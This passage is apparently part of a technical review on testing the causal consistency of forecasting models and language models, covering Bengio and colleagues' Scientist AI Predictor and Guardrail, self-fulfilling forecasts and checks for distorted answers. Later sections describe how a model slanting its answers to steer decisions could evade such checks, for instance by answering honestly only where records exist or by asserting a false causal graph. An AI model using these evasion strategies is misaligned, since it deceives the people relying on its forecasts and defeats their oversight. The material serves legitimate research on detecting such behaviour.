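Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, built a benchmark that comes close to a consistency test for such networks. They generate a synthetic world and give an estimator different columns of the same data. One version includes the confounder, which allows back-door adjustment. Another hides it but includes a variable on the path from treatment to outcome, which allows front-door adjustment. A third includes an instrument, and a fourth includes two noisy measurements of the confounder. By design, each version determines the same effect, so a network's four estimates should agree. However, Jung and colleagues score each estimate against the known effect instead of comparing the estimates with each other.

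They tested CausalPFN, Do-PFN, a third network called CausalFM, and modular estimators on 40 worlds. A modular estimator takes predictions from an ordinary predictor (here mostly TabPFN, a PFN that predicts without modeling interventions) and puts them into a causal formula that the user chooses. The modular estimators had the lowest error in every version except the one with the instrument, where CausalFM did best.

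Two further tests change the world and check how the estimates respond. In the battery example, the "Stay" test would make newer batteries worse than older ones by the same amount that they were previously better. This wouldn't affect the benefit of slow charging, so the estimated benefit shouldn't change. The "Move" test would double the influence of cell temperature on capacity. The entire charging effect runs through cell temperature, so the estimated benefit should double. CausalPFN's estimates tended to change in the Stay test, while Do-PFN's tended not to follow the change in the effect in the Move test. CausalFM made both mistakes, depending on the columns. The modular estimators generally did better on both tests.

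The comparison is somewhat unfair to CausalPFN and Do-PFN, because they received the extra columns as ordinary features, with nothing to mark one as an instrument. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that not every network was trained for every version.

The benchmark also includes a check on real data that needs no causal graph, only the order of events. Using data from three randomised trials, the researchers used each method to estimate the treatment's effect on something measured before treatment, such as the effect of a re-employment bonus on earlier earnings. This effect must be zero. In the Illinois trial, Do-PFN's mean squared error was 0.125, more than five times that of any other method. In the other two trials, its results were not unusual.

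### Agreement by design

Whether the answers must agree depends on how a model produces them.

| Design | How it answers a question about do(x) | Agreement it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| One learned mechanism per variable, joined by a graph | Replaces the mechanism for X and runs the rest | Every equation that the graph implies, apart from sampling error |
| Predictor plus a causal formula | Puts its own predictions into the formula | That formula only |
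| Do-PFN, CausalPFN | Returns the network's output | None |
| Language model | Replies to a question in words | None |

Models in the first row, such as Neural Causal Models (NCM) and diffusion-based causal models (DCM), work like the hand-written gas grill model, with trained networks in place of the equations. Their observational and interventional answers come from the same mechanisms, so the answers can't violate the do-calculus for the model's own graph, and running the checks would only test the code.

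The guarantee in the second row is narrower. A back-door estimate and a front-door estimate computed from the same predictor can disagree if the predictor makes errors, because they use different predictions from it.

A guarantee of agreement doesn't ensure accuracy. *CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) tested four methods that build a causal model from data (NCM, DCM, VACA and CausalNF) on randomly generated causal models. With linear mechanisms, DCM had the lowest mean squared error, 0.15 against 0.42 to 0.46 for the others, but its worst single error was 34. VACA crashed or returned invalid numbers for 53% of the questions. With small neural networks as the true mechanisms, DCM instead had the highest error of the four. Its error also nearly tripled, from 0.027 to 0.078, when the researchers cut the data from 1,000 samples to 50, while NCM's hardly changed.

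A built-in formula also does not determine which procedure to use. Jung and colleagues found that, on a benchmark derived from a job-training programme, TabPFN's mean squared error was ten times as high with one back-door procedure as with another. On a different benchmark, the two procedures were about equally good.

### How often a correct model fails

CausalProfiler also runs the do-calculus checks themselves, though not on trained models. To confirm that their generator works, Panayiotou and colleagues tested whether each of Pearl's three rules held in random causal models with four to six variables. For every set of variables that met a rule's condition, they drew 50,000 samples for each side of the rule's equation and used a statistical test to decide whether the two distributions were the same.

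| Rule | Comparisons | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (add or drop an observation) | 3,378 | 3.85% |
| 2 (exchange an intervention for an observation) | 5,065 | 5.96% |
| 3 (add or drop an intervention) | 5,169 | 6.25% |
| All | 13,612 | 5.55% |

These causal models had no hidden variables and the program had their graphs, so the rules must hold exactly. Unless the code has a bug, the failures are false alarms. Panayiotou and colleagues attribute most of them to chance variation in the samples, and the 5.55% failure rate is about what one would expect if the tests used the customary 5% significance level. However, their counts are not quite consistent. Each comparison consists of many smaller tests and should fail only if at least one of them fails, yet they report 755 failed comparisons and only 570 failed smaller tests.

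Anyone who tests a learned simulator this way needs such a baseline. Failed comparisons are a sign of incoherence only if the simulator has clearly more of them than a model known to be correct has on the same tests with the same number of samples. A failure rate of 5% is not enough by itself.

### Comparing two models on the same graph

Sometimes people need to check whether two models agree. An engineer may want to know whether a circuit behaves as the simulator predicted, or a laboratory whether retraining has changed a causal world model. Trying every intervention would be impractical for all but the smallest graphs.

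Acharya, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Testing Causal Models with Interventions*, prove that far fewer interventions are enough. They call two models ε-far if some intervention makes their probabilities for some event differ by more than ε. For n discrete variables on a known graph, a number of interventions proportional to log n is enough to tell identical models from ε-far ones, with at least a two-thirds chance of being right in either case. Going from 10 variables to 100 therefore only about doubles the number of interventions needed, although the number of possible interventions, each of which can set many variables at once, rises from 3^10 to 3^100.

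No method can do much better. Acharya and colleagues show that some graphs require a number of interventions proportional to log n, even if the tester chooses each one after seeing the results of the last.

The result assumes that no variable has many direct causes and that hidden confounders link only small groups of variables. Both limits strongly affect the lower bound, in which log n is multiplied by k^(ℓd − 2), where k is the number of values a variable can take, d is the largest number of direct causes and ℓ is the size of the largest group linked by hidden confounders. For yes/no variables, the multiplier is 16 when d = 3 and ℓ = 2, and 1,024 when d = 4 and ℓ = 3.

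Nearly the same number of interventions is enough if the two models share an unknown graph and the tester knows only limits on d and ℓ. But each intervention takes a number of samples roughly proportional to n/ε², and each sample must include a value for every recorded variable. A simulator can produce these samples easily, but a language model would have to generate complete cases, one battery at a time, and the frequencies in those cases might not match the probabilities it gives when asked directly.

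## Interventions on the model's own predictions

So far, every intervention has been on something outside the model, such as a battery or a barometer. But once people read a forecast, it is also an event in the world, with causes and effects. If a model predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A tester can therefore treat the model's output as another variable and ask both observational and interventional questions about it.

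### The Scientist AI Predictor

The Scientist AI design of Bengio and colleagues makes such questions part of training. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement in ordinary language and some context, and returns a probability that the statement is true. Training moves these probabilities towards the Bayesian posterior implied by a broad prior and a fixed dataset. Most entries in the dataset record that somebody made a claim, with the source and date. The Predictor has to explain why people made the claim, and the claim's truth is one of the unknowns in that explanation.

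The Scaffold, which is the code around the Predictor, decides whether to release a number or abstain. Before releasing anything, it queries the Guardrail, which is the same Predictor answering questions about harm. The design treats the Predictor's answer and the released forecast as two different quantities, because only the released forecast affects the world.

Under Requirement 3.28 of the paper, the Predictor must correctly answer questions about what happens if someone sets a released forecast to a given value, and no learning signal may pass back through released forecasts into the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues suggest generating such questions from small sampled causal graphs. They also suggest staging toy situations in which a forecast affects the outcome and adding the results to the data. They concede that the formal language in which they define the Predictor does not yet include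 expressions with do( ), and they leave adding them to later work.

### Beliefs about the past must stay put

According to Remark 3.29, the Predictor has to learn that adding an imposed forecast to a question may change the Predictor's answers about the future, but not its answers about the past. This is Rule 3 of the do-calculus applied to the model's own output, since releasing a forecast cannot affect anything that happened before the release.

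Suppose a system reads a bank's confidential accounts and, if they look bad, releases a forecast that the bank will probably fail. Otherwise it releases nothing. The hidden past fact is whether the bank made heavy losses last year, which has a probability of 0.2. The system releases its forecast for 80% of banks with heavy losses and for 20% of the others. The chance that a bank fails depends on its losses and on whether depositors see the forecast:

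| | Forecast released | Nothing released |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy losses | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| No heavy losses | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Someone now asks the Predictor about the bank, mentioning the release but not the accounts. (The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, so it no longer has them.) If the system released the forecast in the normal way, the release is evidence of what the accounts contained:

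P(losses | release) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5

P(failure | release) = 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.45

If instead an employee published the forecast by accident, before anything had read the accounts, the release is evidence of nothing. It still frightens depositors:

P(losses | do(release)) = 0.2

P(failure | do(release)) = 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.30

The same calculation for silence completes the table.

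| | Heavy losses last year | Failure next year |
|---|---|---|
| Release observed | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Release imposed | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Silence observed | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Silence imposed | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The model must give the same probability of past losses whether someone imposes a release, imposes silence or does neither. A model that gives 0.5 for an imposed release fails this check by 1.39 in log-odds. Like the test on earnings from before the re-employment bonus, the check requires only the order of events, not a fuller causal graph. It doesn't constrain how much the forecast affects the future, so a model that left out depositors would pass.

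The question must not mention anything that happened after the release, or a test that requires equal answers could fail a correct model. If the bank has failed, for example, the probability of heavy losses should be 0.47 after an imposed release (0.14/0.30) and 0.67 after an imposed silence (0.08/0.12). The probability is lower after a release because the forecast partly accounts for the failure.

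Bengio and colleagues define the past as the statements recorded in the training data and anything that could have influenced them. The bank's losses between data collection and the release would therefore count as "future", and their remark would allow an imposed forecast to change the model's answer about those losses. A tester should instead treat everything before the release as the past, because a forecast cannot cause losses that came before it.

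A model can also pass the check without distinguishing observed reports from imposed ones. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, points out that the two differ only if the predictor models the process that generates its reports. If it treats its reports as outside inputs, both questions have the same answer. A model that put past losses at 0.2 in all four rows of the table would pass for this reason. The tester therefore also needs the observational answers. A pass is evidence that the model distinguishes the two cases if its answer moves to 0.5 when the system released the forecast normally and stays at 0.2 when someone imposed it.

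### Models that learn from their own actions

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, studied the failure that this check would catch, which they call self-delusion. Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model then has to choose without being told where the prize is, and it picks box 1 at random. In the records, the prize was always in the box that was opened, so conditioning on its own choice gives a probability of 1 that the prize is in box 1. If it had picked box 2, it would have been just as certain that the prize was there. Treating the choice as an intervention leaves the probability at 1/2, which is correct.

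When a model chooses repeatedly, the mistake can persist despite much contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulated an expert playing five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert plays the best one with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model imitates this expert without knowing which machine is best. If the model plays machine 3 and loses, the loss should divide by 3 (0.25/0.75) the odds that machine 3, rather than any given other machine, is the best. But if the model also treats its own choice as the expert's, that choice multiplies the odds by 6 (0.6/0.1), so the odds double overall despite the loss.

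In one simulated run of 20 rounds, such a model played machine 3 in 19 rounds, although that machine paid out only 5 times and was not the best. When the model conditioned on its own actions, it settled on the best machine in one of three runs. When it treated its actions as interventions, it played the best machine in at least four of the last five rounds in all three runs. These six runs only illustrate the effect, which the arithmetic explains.

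A language model can have the same problem because it predicts each word from text that includes its own earlier words. It learned from writers who often knew things that their text didn't state, so in the training data a confident claim was evidence that the writer had grounds for it. When the model generates the claim itself, there are no such grounds. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that writes that Maxwell is the author of a text and then takes this claim as input. The effect is small if the context already reveals the hidden facts. In the bank example, if the question included clear evidence of the losses, the answer would be nearly the same whether the release was observed or imposed.

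Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching as a remedy. During training, the network chooses an action, and then an expert who knows the hidden fact shows what they would have done at that point. The training penalises the network for giving the expert's action a low probability, and no gradient passes through the action the network took. Requirement 3.28 likewise blocks the learning signal at the released forecast. But counterfactual teaching needs an expert available during training, because a recording doesn't show what the expert would have done after the network chose differently. The network also has to learn x and do(x) in effect as separate symbols, so a history of three yes/no items has 64 versions instead of 8.

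That is a reason to test the Predictor's interventional answers. The paper's training objective reaches its minimum only when every answer matches the posterior, in which case the observational and interventional answers would agree. A real Predictor will stop short of that minimum, and then nothing forces its answers about do(release) to agree with its other answers.

### What the Guardrail compares

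These answers carry weight because the Guardrail uses them to decide what to release. For a harmful event H, it computes

excess = logit P(H | do(release)) − logit P(H | do(no prediction))

and counts a negative result as zero. If the excess reaches a threshold, the system withholds the forecast. Both terms are interventional answers about the system's own output.

Let H be the bank's failure. The excess is logit(0.30) − logit(0.12) = 1.15. If the Guardrail failed the past-and-future check and treated an imposed release or silence as evidence about the accounts, it would compute an excess of logit(0.45) − logit(0.07) = 2.39. With a threshold of 2, it would wrongly withhold the forecast.

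This mistake would sometimes reverse the sign of the estimated effect. A flood-warning system issues most of its warnings before real floods, so more people drown after a warning than when there is no warning, even if every warning saves lives. A Guardrail that compared the observational answers would suppress the warnings. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the Guardrail usually sees the context of the original question, which in these examples would include the accounts or the river levels. The observational and interventional comparisons then differ only because of what that context leaves out.

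### Forecasts that make themselves true

A released forecast must also remain the Predictor's estimate after the Predictor accounts for the effects of releasing that specific number. Several numbers may meet this condition, or none may.

Heitzig considers a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. If the system announced 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, that number would become the correct probability. The question doesn't determine which of these to announce, so the system's choice helps decide whether the startup succeeds. Bengio and colleagues avoid this problem inside the Predictor, since each imposed forecast has its own well-defined consequences. The Scaffold makes the choice instead, and must follow explicit, audited criteria, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted harm.

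Heitzig would remove the choice by using a fixed rule to determine a set of probabilities to report. The rule picks the smallest set that matches the outcomes that could follow if readers acted on any part of it. In a worked version of the startup example, this set covers roughly 0.10 to 0.26 plus some scattered higher points. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because the construction starts from the 0.4 chance of success if no answer is given and moves downwards from there. A variant that must include every self-fulfilling number returns everything from 0.10 to 0.90, which is even-handed but gives the founder very little information. Heitzig presents the proposal as a complement to the Scientist AI programme and acknowledges that a Scaffold releases one output, not a set.

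Heitzig objects to predicting what would happen if nobody read the answer, because the founder will read it and the answer would describe a world she isn't in. The Guardrail uses a prediction for a world without the forecast, but only as a baseline.

### Consequence-invariance

Self-fulfilling forecasts also show that a Predictor can be accurate and still steer outcomes. Bengio and colleagues describe a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step. If the released forecast gives an upward move a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, that becomes the actual probability, so any forecast in this range is perfectly accurate. A Predictor could therefore push the number towards 5 by forecasting 0.75 whenever it is below 5 and 0.25 whenever it is above.

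Consequence-invariance is meant to exclude this. It requires a Predictor to give the same answers before and after any relabelling of future outcomes that leaves the past alone and preserves every prior probability. In the example, we can swap up and down, so the forecast of an upward move from any position must equal the forecast of a downward move from its mirror image. At zero, which is its own mirror image, the forecast must be 0.5. The Predictor that steers towards +5 violates the condition because it forecasts 0.75 there, but a Predictor that steers towards zero from both sides satisfies it. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which the paper doesn't analyse.

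Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant. A trained Predictor may not be, if only because its errors are lopsided, so they impose the condition on the training process. They call the property a specification "rather than a practical black-box test", because demonstrating a violation requires finding a relabelling that preserves the prior and moves the relevant events. Such a relabelling was easy to find for a number on a line, but for the bank, swapping "fails" and "survives" doesn't work because the two have different probabilities and different consequences for everything else.

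The past-and-future check is a practical black-box test, but it does not test for steering. The Predictor that steers towards +5 could pass by answering every question about the past correctly. The check does not show whether its steering would affect other interventional answers.

### What the paper proves and what it assumes

The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if releasing its forecasts, with the Guardrail in place, raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit compared with never answering. When all possible Predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. At every step of training, the probability of having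 a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R.

The proof is short once we grant that C exists, so the theorem's value depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would need many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its forecasts. They can't compute either number. To give a sense of scale, they imagine a mental-health chatbot whose Guardrail would have to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each of 100 users for serious harm to occur. If 1% of Predictors make each error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. They stress that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. This caution is warranted because the share would be 1% if a single mistaken belief caused all 10,000 errors.

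The argument also depends on the Guardrail being adequate if the Predictor were perfect. Many releases that each add an acceptable risk could together add an unacceptable one, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. "Dangerous" is relative to the posterior, so the theorem doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal. It also doesn't cover people who misuse an honest Predictor, or ordinary uncoordinated mistakes.

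The paper reports no experiments and leaves empirical validation to future work. Before it came out, Bengio said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the nonprofit LawZero, where he is scientific director, still had to demonstrate the approach on a small scale. He expected the early versions to be "scrappy" and said that the mathematics probably wouldn't apply to them, because they wouldn't meet all its conditions. The past-and-future check doesn't rely on those conditions, so testers could run it on even these early versions if they accept questions about their own releases.

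## The argument that distortion shows first in interventional answers

A tester has to check answers about the future to catch a Predictor that slants its forecasts. The causal check needs a graph, which the probability check doesn't, so it is worth the extra work only if it catches distortions that the probability check misses.

A check that flags every model will catch every distorted one, so one check is more sensitive than another only if it flags a larger share of distorted models when both flag the same share of honest ones. Suppose honest models' residuals are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. A tester who accepts 5% false alarms must ignore residuals smaller than 0.39. A distortion that adds 0.59 to the residual is then flagged 84% of the time, and one that adds 0.29 only 30% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about the noise that Potash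 measured in Grok, Gemini and GLM on the hidden-variable items, those rates fall to 22% and 9%. A causal check could therefore lose any advantage if its questions are also harder for honest models.

### The argument

The case for causal checks goes as follows:

1. To steer a decision, a model has to change what people believe their actions will do.
2. People can compare the model's observational answers with records.
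3. The equations of the causal graph tie the interventional answers to the observational ones.
4. So a distortion that matters must either leave a residual or contradict the records.

Bengio and colleagues make a related argument about the explanations their system can give for an answer. If an explanation looks plausible but doesn't support its conclusion, the probabilities of its steps can't all be consistent, and training penalises the inconsistency. But their argument relies on ordinary probabilistic consistency, not on comparing regimes.

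A distortion must reach a minimum size to change the laboratory's choice. Suppose the laboratory picks whichever charging protocol the model rates higher. If that protocol is actually worse by L, the errors in the model's two ratings must add up to at least L. On the 500 batteries, slow charging is better by 0.072. A model whose ratings are distorted towards fast charging can close this gap by raising P(kept | do(fast)) from 0.454 to just above 0.526, which leaves a residual of 0.29. It can also move both answers to 0.49, which leaves residuals of about +0.14 and −0.14. Each of these smaller residuals is easier to miss, so a tester should also check the difference between them, which is still 0.29 but noisier than a single residual.

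If two protocols are nearly tied, a tiny distortion is enough to determine which one the laboratory chooses. The laboratory then loses little on the measure it asked about, but it could lose a lot on one it never asked about, such as the risk of fire.

### A model that favours fast charging

Now suppose the model makes fast charging look clearly better by answering 0.60 for P(kept | do(fast)) and leaves its other answers unchanged. Its observational answers still match the laboratory's table and each other. The back-door formula still implies 0.454, so the residual is 0.405 − (−0.183) = 0.59.

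The laws of probability can also detect this distortion, so the causal check isn't needed to find it. The model's component answers about imposed fast charging (the mix of lines and each line's chance of lasting) are still undistorted and also combine to 0.454, so the gap is again 0.59. The probability check needs five answers, the same number as the back-door check.

The causal check has an advantage once the model extends the distortion to its other answers about imposed charging. Suppose it raises the chance that an older battery lasts under imposed fast charging from 0.177 to 0.507. Then 0.442 × 0.507 + 0.558 × 0.674 = 0.60, so the answers about imposed charging agree with each other. The limits that hold under every graph don't detect the distortion, because they allow anything from 0.102 to 0.784. The causal check does, because the model still gives an older battery a 0.177 chance of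 lasting if the technicians *chose* fast charging, and under the graph this must equal the chance under imposed fast charging.

The model can remove that conflict by also raising P(kept | fast, older line) to 0.507, which brings the causal residual to zero. But older-line batteries make up 71% of the fast-charged ones, so the model's answers now imply a P(kept | fast) of 0.555, while the recorded figure is 0.321. If the model still gives 0.321 when asked for P(kept | fast) directly, its answers violate the law of total probability by 0.97 in log-odds, which is more than the causal residual it removed. The violation is larger because older-line batteries are only 44% of the whole population, so a false answer about them shifts the observational total more than the interventional one.

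| What the model has changed so far | Gap under the probability laws | Back-door residual | Laboratory's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall answer for imposed fast charging | 0.59 | 0.59 | Agree |
| Also the answer for older batteries under imposed fast charging | 0 | 0.59 | Agree |
| Also the answer for older batteries that technicians fast-charged | 0.97 | 0 | Disagree |
| Also every observational total that depends on it | 0 | 0 | Disagree |

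The argument holds on these counts, since every row has a gap, a residual or a conflict with the records. But the second row is the only one where the causal check detects something that the other two checks miss.

The records also protect less against distortion if the model distorts its figure for newer batteries instead. It could reach 0.60 by raising their chance of lasting under fast charging from 0.674 to 0.935. That raises the implied P(kept | fast) only to 0.396, because few newer batteries were fast-charged. If the laboratory had published only the totals for each protocol, the check would compare the 63 of 159 fast-charged batteries that the model's figure implies lasted with the 51 in the records. The difference is about two standard deviations, which could be chance. The full table would expose the distortion, because the model's figure implies that 43 of the 46 newer fast-charged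 batteries lasted, and only 31 did.

### Steering with a weather forecast

A model's output can steer a decision without mentioning any action. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, describes a mayor who must choose between the town park and a private banquet hall for a ceremony. She asks the local forecaster for the chance of rain and rents the hall if it is above some threshold. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback. If the threshold is 40% and the forecaster's real estimate is 35%, answering 41% is enough to get the owner the booking.

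The mayor's choice doesn't affect the weather, so the lie is in an observational answer. The lie does in a sense change what she believes her action will do, because she now expects guests in the park to get wet, but that belief follows correctly from the false forecast. Asked how likely rain is if she holds the ceremony in the park, the forecaster can say 41% again. The two answers are then equal, as Rule 3 requires, and the residual is zero.

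We can detect this forecaster's errors only by comparing its forecasts with the weather, which is slow. If it rains on 35% of the days with a 41% forecast, the expected shortfall in rainy days reaches two standard deviations after about 270 such forecasts.

To cancel the expert's stake, Boutilier subtracts whatever the expert gains from the decision that the report led to. He subtracts it from a proper scoring rule, a payment for accuracy under which no other report has a higher expected payoff than the honest one. If the kickback is $50, the mayor deducts $50 whenever she rents the hall. Boutilier proves that payments of this form are the only ones under which an expert with a known stake can never expect to gain by misreporting. The expert doesn't need to know the mayor's threshold, only which decision she took.

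If the mayor knows the stake only roughly, the forecaster still has a limited incentive to lie. Suppose she can place each of the forecaster's possible gains within a $2 range and always deducts the midpoint. Then no lie can improve the forecaster's expected payoff by more than $2. With a quadratic payment under which a misreport of 10 percentage points costs $2 on average, the best lie is at most 10 points from the truth. She would have to quadruple the payment for accuracy to halve that distance. Boutilier also points out that the incentive is greatest near the threshold, where the mayor has little to lose from a wrong choice.

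These bounds are hard to apply to a trained model, because nobody knows its stake or can put a range on it. Boutilier also suggests picking an expert whose stake is small or matches one's own. The Scientist AI design goes further and aims for a Predictor with no stake.

Other work on forecasters who have a stake in the forecast suggests that lies need not look like isolated errors. In *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Huang and Shoham study a trader who wants the forecast as high as possible and doesn't care about losing money. In equilibrium the trader pretends to have received one of the most favourable pieces of evidence available, and so makes the same forecast as an honest trader who had received that evidence.

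An adviser might also be vague. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) takes its benchmark for language models from the economics of cheap talk, where an adviser can send any message without penalty or commitment. The truth is a number between 0 and 1, and the adviser wants the listener to act on a slightly higher number. If the adviser wants 0.01 more than the truth, it can credibly tell the listener which of seven ranges contains the truth. If it wants 0.12 more, it can credibly say only whether the truth is above or below 0.26. A consistency check on numbers can do little with an answer like "above 0.26".

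### Forecasts that nobody scores

Some organisations base decisions directly on conditional forecasts. In a decision market, traders bet on what will happen under each option, the decision maker picks an option after seeing the prices, and bets on the other options are void.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) describes a manager who will hire one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B 80%. An expert thinks the right figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert reports them honestly, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because B's figure was already right. If the expert instead reports 70% for A and less than 70% for B, the manager hires A and the expert earns money for improving A's forecast. The market never scores the false figure for B, because B was not hired.

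Suppose the market pays $1,000 times the reduction in squared error. Correcting A's forecast earns $10 on average if the manager hires A. Moving B's figure from 80% to 69% would cost $12.10 on average if the manager hired B, but the manager hires A, so that bet is void. The expert therefore earns $10 on average by lying and nothing by being honest. The expert doesn't care who gets the job, so the incentive comes entirely from the scoring. Training a model only on scores for the options people went on to choose would create the same incentive.

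Othman and Sandholm first formalised the problem in 2010. According to Chen and colleagues, they showed that a single expert can have an incentive to be honest about which option is best. But in a market where the decision maker always picks the best-looking option, no scoring rule makes honesty optimal for every trader, even if traders consider only the payoff from their current forecast. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still calls using such markets for real decisions a hard problem.

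Chen and colleagues prove that the incentives can be right if and only if every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts. The market then divides each score by the probability of the chosen option. If the manager hires the worse-looking developer 5% of the time, a forecast about that developer counts twenty times as much when the manager does hire them. In the example, honesty is now worth $10 on average and the lie loses $2.10. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adds that forecasters don't need to know the decision rule as long as they trust it to give every option a chance.

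The drawback is that the manager must sometimes hire the developer who looks worse. As the chance of that approaches zero, the market's largest possible payout grows without limit.

Decision markets create two difficulties for the argument about causal checks. First, the manager acts on P(on time | hired), so the distortion can be in an observational answer, and there may be no interventional answer to compare it with. Second, if a lie succeeds, B never gets the job, so the record that would have exposed the lie never exists. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* describes this kind of manipulation as costless after the event.

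Occasional random choices help with both. When the job is assigned at random, the observational and interventional probabilities are the same, as in a randomised trial. The interventional answer can then be checked directly against the outcomes, without a graph. A laboratory that can randomise therefore has less need for a causal consistency check.

### Actions that nobody has tried

Suppose the laboratory is considering pulsed charging, which it has never used. A model biased towards pulsed charging could give a battery a 0.70 chance of lasting if someone imposes it, with a chance of 0.52 for older batteries and 0.84 for newer ones. These answers are consistent under the back-door formula. The shares of the two lines match the records, and no records exist for the other figures. The graph-free interval runs from 0 to 1, so it excludes no answer. The answers therefore pass every check, whether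 or not they match the model's own estimates.

A tester can sometimes get around this by splitting the new action into steps, some of which have records. In the second laboratory, a battery had a 0.6 chance of lasting if someone kept it cool and 0.3 if someone let it run hot. If pulsed charging also affects capacity only through temperature, P(kept | do(pulsed)) must be between 0.3 and 0.6, so an answer of 0.70 fails. An answer of 0.57 would still be possible and would beat slow charging at 0.54, but it would imply that pulsed charging keeps 90% of batteries cool. The laboratory could test that with a thermometer, without waiting 500 cycles to see which batteries last.

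The argument's reliance on records has a more basic problem. If the laboratory has a record for every term in the formula and trusts the graph, it can calculate 0.454 without the model. People most want a model's answer when the records are missing, as they are for a new policy or for the Guardrail's question about the effects of an unreleased forecast.

Checks against records can still work as an audit. A tester could question the model about old decisions, where lies are easy to expose, and place some trust in its answers about new ones if the old answers are accurate. This assumes that a model that distorts its answers about new decisions would also distort its answers about old ones. A model could pass the audit by answering honestly wherever a record exists and distorting only its other answers.

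### No direct test so far

No experiment seems to have compared causal and probabilistic checks on a model known to distort its answers, so the claim that causal checks are more sensitive is untested. Potash ran both kinds of check, but on models with no known incentive to distort their answers.

The nearest experiment is in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which tests a method for finding biases that a language model doesn't mention in its reasoning. To validate the method, the researchers planted biases in Gemma-3-27B-it through its instructions, telling the model to hide the bias in 40 cases and state it openly in another 40. The method found 34 of the 40 hidden biases, with the right direction each time, and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. But all 80 cases had a planted bias, so they don't show how often the method would report a bias in an unbiased model. The experiment also didn't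 compare causal and probabilistic checks.

*The Confidence Game* (2026) gives a language model its true chance of getting a task right, then has it choose how much confidence to signal to a user who may or may not rely on it. Because the experimenters know the true chance, they can measure the distortion exactly. A causal version could give a model the correct value of P(kept | do(fast)) and a reason to prefer fast charging.

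For a fair comparison, the same model should answer the same questions with and without the stake. The tester would set both thresholds on the runs without the stake, so that each check raises the same number of false alarms, and allow each check the same number of questions. Comparing average coherence scores instead would be a mistake, because a model can score well without using its input. On *JevBench* (2026), which tests models against probability laws, a model that ignores its input and gives every possible answer the same probability scores 89.4 for coherence.

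The experiment should also record how each distortion affects the decision. *Probability Contracts* (2026) does this for ordinary probability questions. Because the exact answers are known, it can measure the error that a model's reports share and the loss from the decisions they lead to, as well as the disagreement between the reports. Shared error matters here because a model whose answers all fit the same lie, as in the last row of the battery table, may show no disagreement.

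The outcome would probably depend on how many related answers the models distort. If they change only the answer that the decision depends on, a probability check with enough questions should do as well as a causal one. Neither check will detect the distortion if they change every related answer. Causal checks would do better on models that keep their answers about imposed charging consistent but don't adjust their answers about the technicians' own choices to match.

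## How a distorted model can stay causally consistent

A model that gives false probabilities under an agreed causal graph has to change more and more of them to stay consistent, until its answers conflict with the laboratory's records. A model that gives a false graph can avoid this conflict while giving accurate observational probabilities. Such a distortion may neither leave a residual nor contradict the records, even if it is large enough to matter. The argument for causal checks assumed that any distortion that large would do at least one of these.

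### Reversing one arrow

Suppose a model that favours slow charging has the charging protocol affect which production line a battery comes from, and not the reverse. In this model, the production line is a step between charging and capacity instead of a confounder, so there is nothing to adjust for. The model gives P(kept | do(slow)) = 0.598 and P(kept | do(fast)) = 0.321, which raises the estimated benefit of slow charging from 0.072 to 0.277.

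A tester who builds the check from the model's own graph will find no fault, because under that graph the observational and interventional answers should be equal.

No observational question can expose the false graph either, since the two graphs are Markov equivalent. The true graph gives the share of batteries that are both newer and slow-charged as P(newer) × P(slow | newer), or 0.558 × 0.835. The false graph gives it as P(slow) × P(newer | slow), or 0.682 × 0.683. Both products are 0.466, and the two graphs use the same factor for capacity. Spiegler's *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?* relies on Verma and Pearl's general test for Markov equivalence. Two graphs fit the same observational distributions if and only if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same *v-colliders*, which are colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. Both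 battery graphs link all three pairs, so neither has a v-collider.

Time order rules out the false graph, because the factory made each battery before anyone charged it. The tester can ask the model how likely a battery is to have come from the newer line if someone orders a particular charging protocol for it. To stay consistent with its graph, the model must give a probability of 0.683 for slow charging and 0.289 for fast charging, as if the order could change which line made the battery.

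### Alleging an unseen confounder

A more carefully built model would keep the line first and add an unrecorded factor, such as the technicians also taking account of how warm a battery's storeroom was. The only limits left would then be the wide ones that hold under every graph.

| What the model says about the causes | P(kept \| do(slow)) | P(kept \| do(fast)) | Benefit of slow charging |
|---|---|---|---|
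| Line affects charging (true) | 0.526 | 0.454 | 0.072 |
| Charging affects line | 0.598 | 0.321 | 0.277 |
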